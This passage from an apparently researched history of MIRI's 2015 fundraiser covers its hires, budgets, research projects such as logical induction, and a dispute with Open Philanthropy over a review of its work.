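MIRI had no comparison group and could not easily have made a useful one. It could have offered a match to a random half of its mailing list and sent the list of targets to the other half. But with about 260 donors and gifts from $10 to $25,000, two or three large gifts from the same half could have outweighed any effect of the format.

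There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the new format removed a limit on donations. In a matching drive, the main reason to give now disappears once the match runs out. The summer drives of 2013 and 2014 both finished at or just above $400,000, the point at which the matching money ran out. In the comments on *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), one regular donor to MIRI decided to give to the Center for Applied Rationality instead, partly because the match was gone. Another had given $5,000 to get Thiel's three-to-one match and described it as borrowing from future contributions.

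In 2015 donors had no such reason to stop. They gave another $132,000 after the drive passed $500,000, even though the next target was a million dollars away and clearly out of reach. Some were evidently willing to fund part of a plan. A match with a much higher cap might also have kept them giving, but MIRI would first have had to find donors willing to pledge that much.

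## The hires and projects that followed

On 31 August 2015, the last day of the drive, MIRI announced three new researchers: Andrew Critch, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. It credited its supporters with this growth, though that was truer of some hires than of others. One of the three seems never to have started work.

### Who joined in 2015

Jessica Taylor became the fourth member of the core research team on 1 August. She had recently finished a master's degree at Stanford, where she studied machine learning, and had accepted the job before the drive began. Critch, who joined on 1 September, had a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and had worked as an algorithmic stock trader. MIRI presented him as a new hire, but he filled the September position that it could already afford before the drive.

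The fundraiser more plausibly explains the hiring of Garrabrant and Bárász, though the summer's events also contributed. MIRI said its six workshops and three-week fellows programme led directly to both job offers. Garrabrant was finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA and had been posting a stream of new results on MIRI's research forum. He joined in December.

Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had attended MIRI's earliest workshops. He was due to start in November 2015 but postponed because of unexpected personal circumstances. In August 2016 MIRI expected him "at a future date" (MIRI 2016), and in October it still described him as signed on (MIRI 2016).

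Bárász probably never joined. When Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff joined in April 2017, MIRI (2017) called this its first wave of new research fellowships since 2015, so Bárász had not started by then. He was not among the four new full-time researchers named in MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) does not list him among the year's hires either, although it also omits Herreshoff, who did join.

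The core team grew from three researchers in July to six in December. Six was the bottom of the range MIRI had given for its $250,000 target and four fewer than the ten it had given for $500,000. Taylor and Critch were coming anyway, so the fundraiser had added one core researcher by the end of the year.

After the drive, MIRI also began paying researchers at other institutions to spend a significant part of their time on its problems. Its research associates had mostly been unpaid before then. It named seven: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Kaj Sotala and, until he joined full-time, Garrabrant. This had not been one of MIRI's headline plans, but it turned out to be a good way to find staff, since Benson-Tilsen and Demski later joined full-time as well. Two interns, Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman, turned old results into papers.

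### Type theory, visiting scholars and a larger office

In its $500,000 plan, MIRI had promised to hire one or two full-time type theorists. Before the drive closed, it took on an intern, Jack Gallagher, to start writing some of its tools in type theory. It was still looking for a type theorist in December. It held a workshop on type theory in April 2016, and the job advertisement was still open that August. In March 2017, MIRI expected to leave the post unfilled for at least another six months while it settled in other researchers (MIRI 2017). Gallagher was still working on the project as an intern.

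Meanwhile, Fallenstein and Kumar took another route in related work. They used HOL, an existing program for checking proofs, to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next. The trust holds as long as no system can put off a task forever by passing it down the chain. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers called this an important milestone. Gallagher then began building a simple simulated world inside HOL where such reasoners could act. But in August 2016 Soares made the whole topic a lower priority. He wrote that MIRI had learned a lot about practical snags from the HOL work, but that there had been no major theoretical breakthrough since 2012. The case for hiring a type theorist was weaker than it had looked a year earlier.

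MIRI reported no programme that paid professors to spend a summer at its offices. The nearest thing was a series of talks and workshops that it ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* gives the dates as 27 May to 17 June 2016. Over 50 people from 25 institutions came, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), and the speakers included Stuart Russell and other well-known AI professors. About 15 people were present on an average day, so the average visitor attended less than a third of the programme. Short visits are a good way to start conversations, and MIRI said these also led to some collaborations, but they aren't the same as having a professor work on the problems for a summer.

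Another attempt to work with academics failed outright. In January 2016 MIRI announced that it and Russell had won a $75,000 grant from a Berkeley cybersecurity centre. Most of it was to pay a postdoctoral researcher to study corrigibility, the problem of designing AI systems that have no incentive to resist correction. MIRI and Russell had the money but could not fill the post in time, so the project was cancelled.

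The administrative plans were easier to carry out. MIRI hired an office manager, Andrew Lapinski-Barker, and moved to a larger office in December 2015. It had begun hiring for the job before the drive, since Bensinger had advertised it in the July newsletter.

The $1.5 million plan included a larger office and seminars at Berkeley, where MIRI helped run a ten-week series in 2015. The plan centred on recruiting, but MIRI listed no research steward among its hires for 2015 or 2016. MIRI revived some of the plan once it had more money. In December 2017 it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed (MIRI 2017). The next year it gave its "head of growth" a central role in recruiting and ran invitation-only workshops for possible hires (MIRI 2018). By then it was mainly looking for software engineers rather than the young mathematicians it had wanted in 2015.

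### What the larger team cost

On 1 December 2015 MIRI published a budget of about $1,825,000 for the next twelve months. Its budget for 2014 had been $950,000.

| Planned spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research staff and contracted researchers, including associates | $700,000 | 38% |
| New research staff | $150,000 | 8% |
| Administrators' wages and benefits | $475,000 | 26% |
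| Costs of doing business, including slightly over $100,000 in rent | $250,000 | 14% |
| Workshops, fellows programmes, retreats and other research events | $250,000 | 14% |

MIRI's budget was about $152,000 a month, so the $632,000 raised that summer would have lasted just over four months. MIRI expected to have a twelve-month runway on 1 January, the same as before the fundraiser, although each month now cost more.

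The first target for the December drive, $150,000, was almost exactly one month's spending and would let MIRI keep its runway steady in early 2016. With $450,000, about three months' spending, MIRI would be much more confident that it could sustain its growth, and might skip the next summer's fundraiser. With $1 million, it would recruit more heavily and start new projects. The $6 million target was again "a new MIRI". The summer fundraiser's $500,000 target had been meant to speed up MIRI's growth, but by December MIRI needed nearly that much to be confident of sustaining it. The drive fell about $100,000 short of the $450,000 target.

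In January 2016 MIRI said that a team of about ten would require an income of close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. It had budgeted $1,675,000 before any allowance for new researchers. If each additional researcher cost $80,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, four would bring the total to $1,995,000, assuming other costs stayed the same. MIRI expected those costs to grow little. It estimated at the time that it had taken in about $1.3 million in 2015, though its later count was nearly $1.6 million. A good fundraiser could cover the difference for a year, but MIRI would have to pay the salaries every year.

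### Slow hiring in 2016, turnover in 2017

MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, passing its $2 million goal early. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 of this and Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist and entrepreneur, gave $300,000. But only one new member of the research staff started that year. Ryan Carey joined in September as an assistant research fellow, a junior post with a fixed term of one or two years. Demski accepted a job in August but had a doctorate to finish first. MIRI spent $1.73 million, about $100,000 less than planned, because it hired fewer people than expected.

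MIRI said it had deliberately slowed down to integrate its new researchers and write up a backlog of results. But it also admitted that the team had grown somewhat more slowly than expected, which doesn't fit well with Soares's 2015 forecast that MIRI would soon be short of money rather than recruits.

Soares disliked the distinction between a shortage of talent and a shortage of funding. In a comment in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, he imagined MIRI failing to find a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year, and asked which kind of shortage that would be. It's a fair point in general, since a higher salary might attract such a researcher. It explains less about 2016, when MIRI was under budget and waiting for two people who had already agreed to join.

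In March 2017 MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows, and expected to reach ten within three or four months. Whether it did depends on dates that it never published:

| Change in 2017 | Largest possible team |
|---|---|
| March: six fellows and Carey | 7 |
| April: Eisenstat and Herreshoff start | 9 |
| By July: Benson-Tilsen and Demski join, LaVictoire and Taylor leave | 9 |
| By December: engineers Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton join | 11 |

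MIRI's *Our Team* dates Benson-Tilsen's arrival to June, so the team may have reached ten for a few weeks if nobody had left by then. The December figure is a maximum because MIRI said in its review of the year that the researchers on its machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, but didn't name those researchers. Two more full-time researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, had joined by September 2018. The team most likely passed ten between June 2017 and September 2018, two or three years after the fundraiser.

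The machine learning agenda was a product of the 2015 expansion. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch wrote it in 2016, on the assumption that very capable AI systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the day. From that August, it took up about half of MIRI's research time, which Soares called a natural result of hiring people with their own views. MIRI had once tied a second line of research to its $6 million target, and it had now started one without forming a second team. Taylor and LaVictoire had both left by July 2017, and MIRI cut back the work that year after finding the problems less obviously tractable than those in its other research.

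In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's leaders explained that they now thought AI with general, human-like abilities was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. One reason was the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had beaten top players without a great conceptual breakthrough. MIRI began exploring new directions that relied more on programming and experiments. It kept much of this work private, partly to avoid helping anyone build such systems faster and partly to spare its researchers from having to weigh the risks of publishing each result.

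That December MIRI connected the new directions to its 2015 idea of exploring several research programmes once it could support a larger team, though the two were only loosely related. MIRI's income in 2017 was $5.8 million, close to the old top target, and most of it came from cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy. MIRI now planned to hire about ten more research staff in two years, mostly engineers, because it had changed its mind about AI in a way that nobody there had described to donors in 2015. The privacy also meant that donors could no longer judge much of the research they were paying for, even if they knew the mathematics.

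### Logical induction

The new researchers' best-known result, on logical uncertainty, came in 2016, less than a year after Garrabrant joined. In late 2015 MIRI had one algorithm that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned from patterns, and the two seemed incompatible.

Garrabrant's solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. If a ticket pays $1 when a certain far-off digit of π is 8, and nothing otherwise, a price of 20 cents means a probability of 20%. If the market keeps charging 20 cents for such tickets while only a tenth of the digits turn out to be 8, a trader can make money indefinitely by selling them. If tickets for "this calculation outputs 3" and "this calculation outputs 7" together cost more than $1, a trader can sell both at a guaranteed profit, because at most one will pay out. A logical inductor sets its prices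 so that no trader following a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To do this, it has to both learn the patterns and respect the logic.

In June 2015 Soares had named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought logical induction was serious progress on two and perhaps three. It also helped with self-trust, which MIRI had not expected. A consistent system cannot prove that everything its future self proves will be true, but a logical inductor can believe that anything its future self is confident of is probably true. Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, considered the work important.

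Soares called it one step on a path and "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level", meaning that nobody could use it to make an actual AI system safer.

The 2015 donors' share of the credit is a little uncertain. Garrabrant was already producing results as a student and might have found this one anyway. But the division of the problem into two parts came in late 2015 and the first days of 2016, just as he started full-time, and his co-authors included Taylor and Benson-Tilsen, who was then a paid associate. The money probably at least brought the result forward. Garrabrant stayed at MIRI until mid-2024, when, according to MIRI, its agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers.

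### The dispute with Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's sceptical 2016 review covered some preliminary papers that led up to logical induction, but not the finished work. The reviewers found those papers unimpressive. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a $500,000 grant, which MIRI said had a strong chance of renewal.

Under MIRI's fundraising post that autumn, a forum user named Gregory Lewis argued that the review was more damaging than MIRI acknowledged. He thought it was harsh of the review to compare the papers to one to three years' work by an unsupervised graduate student. He could accept doubts about MIRI's choice of problems, because he thought a field with so much uncertainty needed variety. He was more troubled that experts who had examined the work closely thought little of its quality.

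Soares agreed that two of the papers were technically unimpressive, in that their results were easy to get once someone was looking for them. One proof had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was how Garrabrant found the right question. He added that Open Philanthropy had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, which were not necessarily its best by academic standards. Rob Bensinger said that MIRI had also sent a paper written for academics, which a leading AI conference later accepted, and that Open Philanthropy had chosen to leave it out of the review.

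Lewis was not satisfied. Two of the people involved in the review, Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey was the staff member who had spent the 100 hours on study. Lewis wrote that if even they could not see the value of the research, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Both had a point. Choosing a good question is a large part of research, and the result often looks easy afterwards. But an outsider can't tell whether an easy result will lead to further progress until it does, and in the summer of 2016 these hadn't yet. Soares conceded that he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly to Open Philanthropy because he overestimated how many concepts they shared.

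Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in October 2017, recorded in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. By then it had received a very positive outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction, and it saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical. It also gave more because it had since made several other grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

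Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to send the money to MIRI.
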